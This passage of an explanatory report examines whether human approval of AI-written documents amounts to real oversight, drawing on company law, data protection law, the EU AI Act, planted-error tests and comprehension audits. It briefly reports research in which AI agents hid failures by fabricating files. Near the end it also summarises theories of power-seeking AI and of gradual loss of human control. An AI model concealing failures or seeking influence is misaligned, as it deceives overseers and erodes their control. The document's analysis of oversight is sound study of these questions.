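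The court rejected the non-executive directors' argument about volume but still found in their favour. The regulator, ASIC, had to prove that a reasonable director who knew what they knew would have taken particular steps, and it did not. As Mallesons explain, directors may rely on managers without checking their work unless something has made them suspicious, or would have made a careful director suspicious. ASIC's *Federal Court finds two Star Entertainment senior executives breached duties* (2026) records that the regulator will not appeal against the ruling on the non-executive directors. The former chief executive and the former chief legal officer, whom Lee found liable, are appealing.

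If the director in the supplier case received only the line "Moderate risk. Backup in place.", the right to rely on colleagues would probably protect them, because that line would not make anyone suspicious. Each summary in the chain that removed a doubt would have strengthened their defence. But if the board papers included the full report, a court could ask what a careful reader would have noticed on page 14.

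A person who never considered a question also cannot use the defence that Australian law provides for honest business judgments. Star's chief executive claimed that defence for some of his conduct. Lee rejected it because, on his own evidence, the chief executive had not considered the matter and so had made no judgment.

The Australian Institute of Company Directors (AICD), a professional body, had already taken a similar line. Its *Insights snapshot* (2026) says that directors must examine and question the board papers themselves, regardless of any AI summary, and lists relying on such a summary without reading the papers as a warning sign. But in practice, according to AICD's *Using AI on board papers*, Australian directors already use Claude and Microsoft Copilot to decide which papers deserve attention, often before their board has a policy.

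Long board papers are part of the problem. AICD's *AI and board reporting* relates Lee's observation that a long board pack officially informs directors but unofficially protects its preparers from being accused of leaving something out. Lee wanted managers to supply papers that directors can digest without AI. Adding an AI summary to an 1,100-page pack does not meet that request.

### Could a better checker make reliance lawful?

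Duties of care usually depend on what a reasonable person would do, which can change with technology. If an AI checker found 80 percent of the serious errors in a set of accounts and a typical director found 20 percent, a reasonable director would want the checker. Maddocks' *The unread board pack* (2026) mentions academics who argue that directors have a positive duty to use AI, but the firm warns that anyone who relies solely on AI summaries runs a significant risk of liability.

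Fagan (2026) goes further in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, arguing that company law imposes duties of care and loyalty on managers because owners have to give them discretion. If a machine can compute the right decision, managers need less discretion, and those duties matter less. Fagan accepts that no company has reached this point, because businesses keep meeting changes that nobody foresaw.

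The case for directors using the checker is stronger than the case for letting them stop reading. The Centro ruling did not base the duty to read on how many errors directors catch, so a higher detection rate would not by itself satisfy that duty. Middleton wanted directors to compare the accounts with what they knew. An AI system with all of Centro's board papers could have made the same comparison, perhaps better, but the directors would still have had to understand the result and decide what to tell shareholders.

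The statutes are a further obstacle because they protect directors who rely on people. Delaware's list covers officers, employees, board committees and carefully chosen experts. Australia's list is similar, and directors there must also assess the information independently. Neither list includes AI systems, though a report that an employee wrote with AI may well qualify. Maddocks suggests that Lee's caution partly reflects how weak current models are at reasoning and judgment. Better models would remove that reason for the rule, but Lee's stated reason, that the duty belongs to the director personally, would still apply.

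### Automated decisions about individuals

European data protection law deals with nominal review more directly. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision.

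In guidelines adopted in 2018, the EU's data protection regulators regard a decision as "solely" automated if staff routinely apply an automated result without any real influence on it. Adding a person who approves everything therefore doesn't change the decision's status. Human oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture", and must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. That person should consider all the relevant data.

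In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal used this approach against Uber, which had deactivated the accounts of drivers it suspected of fraud. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court thought their involvement was little more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not shown what qualifications and knowledge the reviewers had.

Later that year, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on an earlier step in lending decisions, the calculation of credit scores. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. A bank had refused a woman a loan because of her score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it. It reasoned that the applicant would otherwise have no effective protection,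 because the bank could not explain how the score was calculated and the agency could deny having made a decision. The same reasoning could apply to an AI summary that a manager depends on.

The United Kingdom has since replaced Article 22 with its own rules, in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act does not define "meaningful", but anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision depends on profiling, which means using automated processing to evaluate a person. Ministers can add detail through regulations. The new rules are more permissive than the EU's. An organisation may generally take solely automated decisions if it informs the person and lets them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. The restrictions are tighter when the decision uses sensitive data,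 such as information about health.

### A dismissal approved from a summary

Suppose a team leader uses AI to write weekly performance notes about an employee. After a year, another AI system condenses the notes into a half-page summary that lists 11 missed deadlines and recommends dismissal. A manager approves the recommendation. The notes include the dates of the deadlines, and five of them fell during approved sick leave, but the summary does not mention the leave.

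The manager has the authority to refuse and enough experience to judge the case, which satisfies two of the regulators' conditions. Whether the law accepts the review depends on what the manager did.

| What the manager did | Likely result under the EU guidelines |
|---|---|
| Approved the recommendation, as in every earlier case | Solely automated: the manager had no real influence |
| Read the half page carefully and thought about it | Doubtful: the manager did not consider all the relevant data |
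| Compared the notes with the leave records and heard the employee | Meaningful human involvement |

The middle row is the difficult one, because the manager did read and think. A court might accept that review as meaningful if managers often reject such recommendations. If they almost never do, the employee could cite the SCHUFA ruling and argue that the summary was the real decision. The GDPR lists evaluating performance at work as an example of profiling, which helps that argument. But the SCHUFA ruling concerned a numerical score, and the court has not decided whether a written summary also counts as a decision.

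If the decision was solely automated, an EU employer would need one of the three exceptions. It would struggle to show that the automated decision was necessary for a contract, since a manager could have read the notes. In the UK, the dismissal could still comply with data protection law if the employer offered the safeguards. However, the tighter restrictions would apply if the decision was based even partly on health data, such as the sick leave. In both places, the employee may have a separate claim that the dismissal was unfair.

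### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act applies only to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. These include systems for evaluating staff or deciding on promotions and dismissals, but not an ordinary tool that drafts reports about pump-seal suppliers. A 2026 amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as employment, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

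The main duty falls on the provider, the company that develops the system. It must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, "remain aware" of automation bias, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

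These articles cover much of what an effective review needs, including access to information and the authority to stop the system, but they do less to ensure that the reviewer pays attention. In a 2025 paper on automation bias in the Act, the legal scholars Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier criticise the Act's focus on awareness and on providers, because the bias also arises from the setting in which people work. In Skitka's flight-simulator experiments, reminders to verify the automated aid's instructions had no significant effect, which supports their criticism. The Act is more concrete about some systems that identify people from biometric data, such as their faces, and requires two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it.

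Article 50(4) is more relevant to everyday reports. It requires organisations to disclose when AI generated or manipulated a text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. They need not disclose this if the text has undergone "human review or editorial control" and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for it. The Act does not specify how closely the reviewer must read.

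The European Commission has been developing a voluntary code of practice on how to comply. Under the first draft, from December 2025, publishers who use the exemption would document who held editorial responsibility, how they organised the review, when they approved the text and which version they approved. Publishers should follow the final wording rather than this draft. Such records show that an organisation completed a procedure, but the four entries could be the same whether somebody skimmed the report or read it closely. EY's report on loyalty schemes had three names on it. If EY had a sign-off procedure, it might have been able to complete such a record without anyone trying to open the invented sources.

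The exemption is easier to defend if its purpose is to make someone responsible. Readers of a newspaper article mostly want to know whom to hold accountable for mistakes, and that is whoever has editorial responsibility. Editorial responsibility is much less useful as a sign that the text is accurate.

### Lawyers' filings

Lawyers face a stricter version of the signature rule. Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who presents a paper to a court certifies that they have made an inquiry reasonable in the circumstances and that existing law, or a serious argument for changing it, supports the legal claims. In 1989, the US Supreme Court said the rule aimed to impress on the signer a "personal, nondelegable responsibility". The rule applies to people who file papers, so it does not cover judges, such as the two who withdrew their orders.

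In the 2025 English case *Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank*, a solicitor filed a document that relied on legal research his client had done with AI. Of the 45 cases cited, 18 did not exist. The High Court, which considered the matter together with a similar one, *Ayinde*, said that lawyers must check AI research against authoritative sources, even when someone else did the research. So lawyers cannot assume that somebody earlier in the document chain did the checking. The rule is easy to apply because anyone can look up whether a case exists.

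### Do oversight rules legitimise bad systems?

Ben Green, who researches algorithms in government, argues that laws like these can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he compared the oversight required by 41 policies with research on how people use algorithmic advice, and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide this oversight. The requirement then makes a faulty system look safe enough to adopt, and lets the agency and the vendor shift responsibility to the human reviewer.

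Green would shift the burden of proof to the agency, which would have to justify using an algorithm at all and present evidence that its proposed oversight works before adopting it. The public could then review the proposal. An employer following this approach would have to test its managers on faulty summaries before describing their approval as a safeguard. It could not describe it that way if the managers missed two-thirds of the errors, as the physicians did in the simulation with patient messages.

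One reply is that human oversight is not meant to make up for a bad system. The AI Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks, control data quality and achieve appropriate accuracy. Gaube and colleagues describe Article 14 as a way to reduce the risks that remain after technical safeguards. They also divide oversight into layers, in which one person corrects individual outputs, another looks for patterns across many cases, and a third enforces legal obligations. Someone who compared a year of dismissals might notice that the summaries kept leaving out sick leave, a pattern no single manager could see. Anyone who makes this reply concedes part of Green's argument, because they no longer expect the manager to catch everything.

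The right to contest a decision offers a better reply to Green, whose evidence is mostly about people who must find errors unaided. An employee who contests a dismissal tells the reviewer where to look and supplies the missing fact. A manager who would never have noticed the sick leave can then check five dates in a few minutes. Abolishing the human reviewer would also remove this chance to correct the decision. Green's criticism is therefore weaker against rules that let the affected person give a reviewer evidence than against rules that count a reviewer's presence as protection.

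### What an approval log can prove

Each of these rules eventually depends on evidence of what a reviewer did, which is usually a log. For the dismissal, the log might show that the manager approved the recommendation at 14:02. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* sets out what a record must contain before it can be used to answer a legal question, such as whether a person was able to intervene. The record must identify events in legally relevant terms and include the relationship on which the answer depends. Here, it would have to show that the manager had the authority to stop the dismissal and enough time to do so before it took effect. The AI Act's logging duty in Article 12 does not expressly require logs to include either fact.

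A log that meets both conditions can still be false or incomplete, and it records whether the manager could intervene, not whether they paid attention. Adding how long the notes were open can prove that the manager had too little time to read them, but not that they did read them.

This uncertainty hurts whichever side has the burden of proof. Under the GDPR, an organisation must be able to demonstrate that it complied, so an employer whose only evidence of review is a click is in a weak position, as Uber was. In a case against directors, the regulator or the shareholders must prove the breach, so an equally uninformative record can protect the board. Australian law also treats signed board minutes as evidence of what they record unless someone proves otherwise.

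Testimony has sometimes revealed what the records did not. Jeffrey Stephan's signatures looked valid until a lawyer asked him under oath what he read before signing. In the Trans Union case, the shareholders' lawyers had questioned eight of the ten directors within four weeks of suing. But getting such testimony requires a lawsuit and a candid witness. In the Star case, the non-executive directors did not testify, and Mallesons report that the judge did not hold this against them. He relied mainly on the documents and never heard the directors explain which board papers they had read.

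## How can an organisation check that reading took place, and when can it do without?

An organisation can do without close reading when mistakes in a document are easy to reverse and someone has recently measured how often they occur. For more important documents, it can check that reading took place by planting errors to see whether reviewers catch them, having reviewers record their own judgement before they see the AI's, or questioning them later about what they approved. There is little evidence yet on how well these methods work in offices, and people can game all of them.

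### The case for not reading

Executives have always relied on staff summaries, and a company where everyone read everything would have little time for other work. Most documents also matter less than the supplier report. In the earlier example, a serious error led to a £20,000 loss, and a close reading cost £40 and found half of all errors, so the organisation gained from reading if more than 0.4 percent of documents contained a serious error. If an error costs only £200, that threshold rises to 40 percent. Errors in the notes of a routine meeting usually cost little, because anyone who spots one can correct it the next day.

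Adding a person can also make the result worse. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found signs of this in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) cites a case from the meta-analysis in which the AI alone was right 73 percent of the time, people alone 55 percent, and the two together 69 percent.

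The average covered very different results. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the losses came from tasks in which people made decisions, while content-creation tasks showed gains. When people working alone were better than the AI, the combination of the two usually did better than either alone. The experiments from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 420 newer papers on generative AI and found much the same pattern. People with AI outperformed people alone by about half a standard deviation. In the smaller set of comparisons that also tested the AI by itself, people with AI fell short of the better of the two working alone by about a third of a standard deviation, compared with about a quarter in the 2024 analysis.

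Some experiments had the opposite result. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people answered 55.5 percent of questions correctly by themselves, and help from GPT-4o raised that by an average of 24 percentage points. People working with GPT-4o also did better than GPT-4o alone, and they improved even on questions that the AI could not solve.

These findings suggest that a human reviewer can make results worse, but they don't justify dropping reviewers altogether. Before an organisation can leave a task to its people or its AI alone, it has to know which does better, and few offices have measured this for their reports. The pooled results also concern average performance, and a reviewer who makes nine sound ratings slightly worse but prevents one disaster may be worth having despite a poor average.

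### What changes when the summariser is an AI

A director who has worked with the same assistant for years knows the assistant's habits, such as being careful with figures but too generous to suppliers. Similar knowledge of an AI summariser can become obsolete overnight if the model or its instructions change. The same system may also summarise for every department. If it tends to drop the sources of claims, it could do so for all ten suppliers in the committee's briefing, whereas ten assistants would each have different bad habits.

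A human assistant who could not open a file would normally say so, but Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which AI agents concealed such failures, for instance by giving unsupported results or fabricating files.

Sampling or automated checks can reasonably replace the close reading of every document under these conditions:

- a mistake would cost little, or someone would notice it in time to reverse the decision;
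- there are many similar documents, so a sample reveals something about the rest;
- someone with access to the sources has closely read a random sample since the last change of model or instructions;
- a named person can find out what a document relied on if anyone asks;
- no law requires a person to read the document or make the decision.

Suppose a company produces 1,000 routine documents a year, 2 percent of them contain an error, and each error costs £200. Reading them all would cost £40,000 and prevent about ten of the 20 errors, saving £2,000. Reading a random 50 would cost £2,000 and probably reveal whether the error rate had jumped to 10 percent. But 95 percent of the documents would still go out unread, so sampling is a poor way to protect the company from a single disastrous report.

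*AutoAnalysis* itself replaced close reading with sampling. AI agents screened 15,495 records, chose the 420 papers and extracted the numbers, while the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. Vaccaro and colleagues call this a sanity check and want larger independent audits. Even if the AI handled all 30 papers in a sample correctly, its true error rate could plausibly be almost 10 percent.

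Automated checks are most useful for properties that Mitchell and colleagues describe as not requiring judgement. Software can test whether the columns of a budget add up or whether a cited book exists, and the second test would have caught the error in Deloitte's report. It is harder to check whether a brochure is good enough evidence for a risk rating, and a second AI model may miss the same problems as the first.

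The supplier report fails the first condition, because a stoppage would be expensive and nobody would notice the mistake until deliveries stopped. The organisation needs a way to tell whether a reviewer has read a document like that.

### Planted errors at airports and police departments

For at least two decades, airports have used software to insert pictures of bombs, guns or knives into X-ray images of real passengers' bags. A message then tells the screener whether they caught the threat (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005, *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*).

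The technique partly addresses the difficulty of watching for something that almost never appears. It makes threats more common, gives screeners regular feedback and records how well they do. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, report that screeners at one large European airport missed about 12 percent of the planted threats. The managers in the experiment by Wiles and colleagues missed 59 percent of errors, but a false claim about a second plant, unlike a gun, has no recognisable shape.

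Screeners can game the test by looking for signs that an image is fake. About one planted image in six looked artificial, for example because a bomb lay at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. When 83 screeners examined a set of these images, they found badly aligned threats more easily. But the effect was small. Riz à Porta and colleagues estimate that without such images the airport's miss rate would have been 12.8 percent instead of 11.7.

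Draft One, a product from the body-camera company Axon, uses the audio from an officer's camera to draft a police report, which the officer is supposed to correct and sign. According to Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026), police departments can have the software insert obvious errors, such as "The criminal's hideout was inside a painting, accessed via a secret word." An officer cannot submit or copy the draft until the errors are gone.

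A setting that inserts an absurd sentence into the draft report, such as one about a hideout inside a painting, catches officers who never look at the text. But an officer who only skims would also notice the sentence, and can remove it without comparing the draft with what happened. The setting also gives the department no detection rate, because it blocks any report that still contains the sentence, so every submitted report has passed.

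Departments can also require officers to change between 10 and 40 percent of the words. Under the guide, moving or deleting words counts as a change. An officer could therefore satisfy the rule by reordering sentences without checking any of them, while a careful officer with an accurate draft would have to make pointless edits.

Few departments seem to have wanted the planted errors. *Police Departments Shouldn't Allow Officers to Use AI to Draft Police Reports* (Stanley, 2024), a paper for the civil liberties group ACLU, quotes Axon's chief executive as saying that "most agencies are saying no, they wouldn't use it". The paper also describes a randomised trial in one department in which officers with AI drafts finished their reports no faster than officers without them. A department that saves little time with AI drafts has little time to put into extra checks.

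The digital rights group EFF (2025) found that a software bug had, on at least three occasions, let police officers get around the safeguards in Axon's Draft One against submitting unread reports. At the time, Draft One kept neither the original draft nor the officer's edits, so nobody could reconstruct what an officer had corrected. Axon has since added an option, off by default, to keep the original draft. A department that turns it on can compare the AI's draft with the report the officer filed.

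An office would need subtler errors than Axon's. Someone who knows the subject could change "six weeks" to "six days", which tests whether the reviewer is paying attention to the text, or attribute a claim to the wrong file, which tests whether they open the sources. The software must also restore the correct text afterwards, since a planted error that reached the director would be worse than no test.

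How much an employer can learn depends on how many errors it can plant. If a reviewer finds four of ten planted errors in a year, their true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 74 percent. Ten errors per reviewer are enough to assess a department by combining its reviewers' results, but not to rank individuals. Mitchell and colleagues suggest responding to missed errors with a break, a change of task or retraining. They also warn that such tests are a form of workplace surveillance and that employers may reuse the results in performance evaluations. Reviewers who know their score matters may start to look for planted errors instead of real ones.

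### Judging first and giving reasons

People are more likely to agree with an AI's recommendation if they see it before forming their own view, so the tool built by Zhang and colleagues makes reviewers finish their own evaluation first. It then shows the AI's justification for each criterion and the passages the AI relied on. Reviewers can flag faulty reasoning, and the tool logs their comments.

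This method records what a person thought before the AI could influence them, which most approval systems do not. But Zhang and colleagues have not tested whether reviewers who work this way catch more errors. The method also requires a full reading, and Mitchell and colleagues note early evidence that people dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance on AI.

In a quicker version, the reader commits to a position on only one point. Before opening the summary, the department head could write down what would make a seal supplier "high" risk, perhaps having no other source within two months. This takes a minute or two and gives the department head something specific to look for. In the supplier case, it would have drawn attention to the line about backup production, but would not have shown that the line was false.

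Reviewers can cheat by consulting another AI system first, which leaves no trace in the approval software. They can also give the same safe rating every time, which is easier to detect because a person who independently judges 40 suppliers will rarely rate them all "moderate".

Approvers can also explain their decisions after reading. Mitchell and colleagues propose asking questions at important moments, such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?" An approver could instead write down the strongest objection to the document. Either answer takes a few minutes and gives the next reader something to question. If the director had to name the assumption behind "Moderate risk. Backup in place.", an honest answer would be that a backup exists, and the next reader could ask who had checked that.

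An AI system can answer such prompts too, and people in a hurry will write generic answers such as "relies on accurate data". One test is whether an answer is too specific to fit a different report, as "the six-week figure comes from the supplier" is. As a small comprehension audit, a manager could pick a few answers each month and ask the people who wrote them to elaborate.

### Reading times

Reading-time logs are the cheapest method because document software often collects the data anyway, but they can only rule out a close reading, not confirm one. A 20-page report of 8,000 words takes about half an hour to read at 250 words a minute, so a reviewer who approved it after 90 seconds did not read it closely.

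Trends are more informative than single measurements. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or that take no longer when the material is more complicated. They also suggest tracking whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise. In the supplier case, a log of which files the analyst opened would have been more useful than timing the review, because it would have shown that the analyst never opened the auditor's letter alongside the draft.

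Reviewers who know they are being timed can leave a document open while they do something else. A minimum reading time would also penalise reviewers who concentrate on the doubtful parts, as the specialists in the study by Faas and colleagues preferred to do. Three minutes comparing page 14 with the right letter would have been a better review of the supplier report than half an hour on the other 19 pages.

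### How a comprehension audit works

In a *comprehension audit*, the people responsible for a piece of work must explain it to an independent assessor without AI help. Bodkin and colleagues designed it for companies that develop advanced AI, partly because reviewers in their study of software projects were leaving fewer comments per line of code. The assessor judges the team's understanding rather than the quality of its work, so a team can make an error of scientific judgement and still pass.

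Ideally, the auditors would come from outside the company and stay long enough to learn how it works. They choose work that changes the company's products or beliefs, such as an experiment and its conclusions. They can select work that is important or new, or that shows signs that nobody looked at it closely. They should also select some at random, so that trends across audits are meaningful.

The auditors then study the work without telling the people responsible. If they find good evidence that people understood it, or if the risk is low, they can stop there and write a short report explaining why, unless the work was selected at random. Otherwise they call a meeting at short notice. The company decides who attends, but the auditors can insist that anyone who had a material role be there. If the meeting does not take place in time, the work goes on hold.

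The meeting resembles the oral defence of a thesis and lasts up to about 90 minutes. The auditors ask what the work does, why the team designed it that way, how it can fail and what changed during the work. Participants may use AI to find and display material but not to analyse it or compose answers. They must disclose anything they learned only after finishing the work. The auditors repeat each answer in their own words to confirm that they understood it, then ask follow-up questions.

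At least one responsible person must be able to answer questions about each important aspect of the work, though no single person has to know everything. Bodkin and colleagues expect the people responsible to understand the design, the software's behaviour and the process deeply, and to know the findings well. They do not expect anyone to explain what inside an AI model makes it behave as it does, since nobody in the industry can do that reliably.

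The three grades are pass, conditional pass and failure. A conditional pass covers gaps in less important areas and sets a deadline for closing them. A single critical gap means failure, which pauses the release of any system that depends on the work until the team shows that it understands the work. After repeated failures, the unit loses its authority to release anything and must withdraw affected releases. A team can appeal to a review board, but the restrictions stay in force during the appeal.

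### How many audits are enough?

Auditors cannot examine everything, so they need to know how many audits would reveal a widespread problem. If a share f of the work would fail, one randomly chosen piece passes with probability 1 − f, and n pieces all pass with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one failure is therefore

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a quarter of the work would fail, 17 audits find at least one failure 99 percent of the time, because 0.75 multiplied by itself 17 times is less than 0.01. Rarer failures take many more audits:

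| Share of work that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance of finding a failure | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

Bodkin and colleagues consider 17 audits a quarter to be a modest budget for a company developing advanced AI. For lower failure rates, they would rely more on warning signs to choose what to audit.

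The formula assumes that failures are independent and that an audit never misses one. If audits detect only 80 percent of the work that should fail, a true failure rate of 25 percent appears as 20 percent, and a 99 percent chance of catching at least one failure takes 21 audits. A small office needs slightly fewer audits than the formula gives, because each one covers a larger part of its work. If it produces 40 important reports a quarter and ten would fail, 13 audits are enough.

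After 17 passed audits in a row, a failure rate as high as 16 percent is still plausible. That many audits will probably reveal a lack of understanding if it is common in an office, but they cannot confirm that it is rare.

### Objections to comprehension audits

Nobody has piloted a comprehension audit. Bodkin and colleagues propose a trial of 22 audits, in which two auditors would first grade each team separately to see whether they agree at least 90 percent of the time. The trial could measure reliability and cost, but if the auditors found no gaps in the staff's understanding of their work, it could not show whether there were none or the audit was too weak to find them.

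The obvious way to game an audit is to cram for it. Bodkin and colleagues reply that short notice leaves little time to do so, that follow-up questions expose rehearsed answers, and that auditors should look for evidence that people understood the work when they approved it. These replies are fairly convincing for a complicated software system, but an analyst could learn a 20-page report in an evening. An office would therefore need to give a few hours' notice at most, or rely on notes written at the time of approval. Cramming can also be useful if the prospect of an audit makes people read documents before approving them.

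Audits could also produce scapegoats. To prevent this, Bodkin and colleagues would prohibit retaliation, keep audit results out of performance reviews and make understanding a collective responsibility. Consequences would fall on the team's releases, not on anyone's pay or record. Even so, colleagues will remember whose answer stopped a release. Bodkin and colleagues also expect audits to make people more careful, citing evidence that people check more when they feel accountable for a decision. But that effect may weaken the more an organisation protects individuals from consequences.

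The time an audit takes is the most serious obstacle for an ordinary office. The trial would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time, or roughly 45 and 7 hours per audit. Bodkin and colleagues think this is well worth it for companies at the frontier of AI, where sampling keeps the total manageable, but concede that the method may be hard to use more widely because expert auditors are scarce. Office documents should take much less time to audit. A colleague from another department could read the supplier report and its folder in half a day, then question the analyst for 30 minutes.

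### The supplier report with fewer reviews

A better chain for the supplier report would have fewer reviewers, each with the time and sources to find a serious fault.

| Step | Original chain | Redesigned chain |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst | Skims the AI's report | Answers one question from the folder, then opens the AI's report |
| Automated check | None | AI lists the source of each claim behind the rating, and any file that conflicts with it |
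| Department head | Reviews a one-page AI summary | Receives a copy, but is not a reviewer |
| Committee | Approves a briefing on ten suppliers | Looks for patterns twice a year and approves nothing |
| Director | Signs the briefing | Decides on the costliest suppliers from a page the analyst wrote |

The analyst asks who could deliver pump seals if the supplier's main plant stopped, and how the company knows. To answer, someone has to search the folder for the second plant, and that search turns up both the brochure and the auditor's letter. The AI does the tedious matching of claims to files. In their 2026 update, Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task, but they caution that this comparison does not establish cause.

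If the analyst and the AI both overlook the letter, the director still has a chance to catch the problem, because the analyst's page must state what the rating depends on and where that information came from. "Source: supplier's brochure" would give the director a reason to phone and check. The director has the authority to postpone the decision and records the main objection before approving.

The company should choose which reports to review closely by how serious a failure would be, not by the AI's risk rating. If it closely reviewed only reports rated "high", it would have missed the pump-seal report, because the draft wrongly said "moderate". The company knows which parts it buys from a single supplier before any AI writes about them, so it can use that to choose reports instead.

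None of this has to take longer. Suppose that in the original chain the analysts spent 20 minutes on each of the ten reports, the department heads 12 minutes on each summary, six committee members an hour each and the director 40 minutes, for a total of 12 hours. If three of the ten suppliers are critical, an analyst could instead spend three hours and the director 20 minutes on each of those three, leaving two of the 12 hours for a close reading of one report chosen at random from the other seven.

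The new chain depends heavily on the analyst, so the company should occasionally plant an error in a draft and question analysts about reports they have finished. If analysts were skimming half of their reports, questioning them about just four randomly chosen ones a year would give the company a 94 percent chance of picking at least one that nobody had read closely.

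## Does the office case tell us anything about human oversight of more capable AI?

The office case is some evidence that human oversight of more capable AI could become a formality, but not that people would permanently lose control. Some staff at leading AI companies already say that they barely read code or that they lose track of what they are doing. The comparison is weakest if an AI system has aims of its own, because office research covers mistakes, not faults that a system hides on purpose.

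### Losing control without a takeover

People could lose control to AI without the seizure of power that stories about AI catastrophe usually involve. They would keep formal authority but gradually give up real authority by delegating many decisions to AI systems, each time for reasons that seemed good. The supplier report is a small example. Everyone kept the right to stop the report, but the rating depended on a sentence that nobody had weighed.

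The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described an early version of this idea in *What failure looks like* (2019). He starts from the fact that trial and error works best for goals that are easy to measure. It is easier to reduce reported crime than actual crime, for instance, and easier to persuade someone than to help them find out what is true. He argues that AI would widen the gap between how well we pursue easily measured goals and how well we pursue others. Investors might own shares in increasingly profitable companies while their advisers manipulate them into thinking they are influencing the world. People would correct the measures until the corrections also became too complicated for human reasoning. There might never be a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong. Offices have a minor version of this problem, since they can easily count sign-offs but not how many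 signers understood the document.

Power-seeking AI appears only in the second half of Christiano's essay, which describes systems that seek influence and behave well in training because that is a good way to get it. There, leaders discover that "despite their nominal authority they don't actually have control" over their institutions.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give the fullest version of the theory in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well for two reasons. First, people steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy. Second, these systems depend on people to work, pay taxes and carry out orders, which limits how badly the systems can treat them. This dependence is easy to overlook because it has always existed.

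If AI does most of the work, people are needed less. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them. Companies and governments that insist on close human oversight would lose ground to those that don't. A remedy in one area could also cause trouble in another. For example, state support for everyone who has lost their wages would make people more dependent on a state that needs them less. Eventually people might be "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes".

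The government they describe resembles a document chain. Politicians still make the decisions, but they ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to draft them and what the existing law is. Any review of the AI's work may also rely on AI.

The office case helps to explain only one part of this theory, which is how deliberate control weakens when reviewers stop reading. It is not evidence about the need for human labour, which Kulveit and colleagues think may matter more than deliberate control. A company whose managers skim every report still has to pay its staff and sell to human customers. Careful reading would not restore the bargaining power of citizens whose work the state no longer needed.

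### Would everyone lose control?

Tom Davidson's rough notes, *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, accept that most people could lose power but doubt that everyone would. If machines do all the work, the income goes to their owners, who are people. Governments could tax anything the AI systems earned. A few dozen people would run the leading states and AI companies, and honest AI advisers could warn them of the danger. Davidson guesses that all humans losing power even with aligned AI, which does what people intend, is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

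One reply is that someone can keep formal power but lose real control. British tax officials act in the King's name, but the King has little say over what they collect or how the government spends it. Similarly, an AI system that works for a ministry might serve the institution and not the minister. However, the monarchy is a poor example of power being lost quietly, because English monarchs did not lose theirs by signing papers they hadn't read. Parliament fought a civil war against Charles I, who was then beheaded.

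Another reply is that even perfectly loyal AI representatives might not solve coordination problems. One of Kulveit's co-authors makes this argument in a comment on the blog post *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*. Several small states in an arms race could each have a brilliant AI diplomat and still fail to agree, perhaps because the weaker ones feared that a complicated deal would eventually leave them powerless. The co-author is unsure, and thinks it depends on whether such problems get easier or harder as everyone gets smarter together.

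Davidson also thinks that handing decisions to aligned AI could be good, because people are often selfish and incompetent. That is a reasonable argument, but someone has to establish that the AI is good enough, and people who no longer check its work would have difficulty doing so.

Davidson also argues that a gradual problem gives people time to understand it and respond, with AI to help them. The office evidence makes this less reassuring, because people have to notice a problem before they can respond to it. Nominal reviews leave much the same records as effective ones, and in the best-documented cases of faulty AI text, outsiders found the errors.

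In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises theories of gradual disempowerment for leaving out resistance. Jedlička argues that feedback in these theories only makes matters worse, whereas real people organise, fight back and change their minds. Expectations alone can change the outcome, as when customers who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. Similarly, fear of losing control to AI could provoke a conflict long before the loss occurred.

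Evidence from offices gives some support for this. Some teachers refuse to let AI read student essays for them, many employees object to receiving unread AI text, and judges have told directors that they must read the accounts. It is not yet clear whether any of this makes people read more closely.

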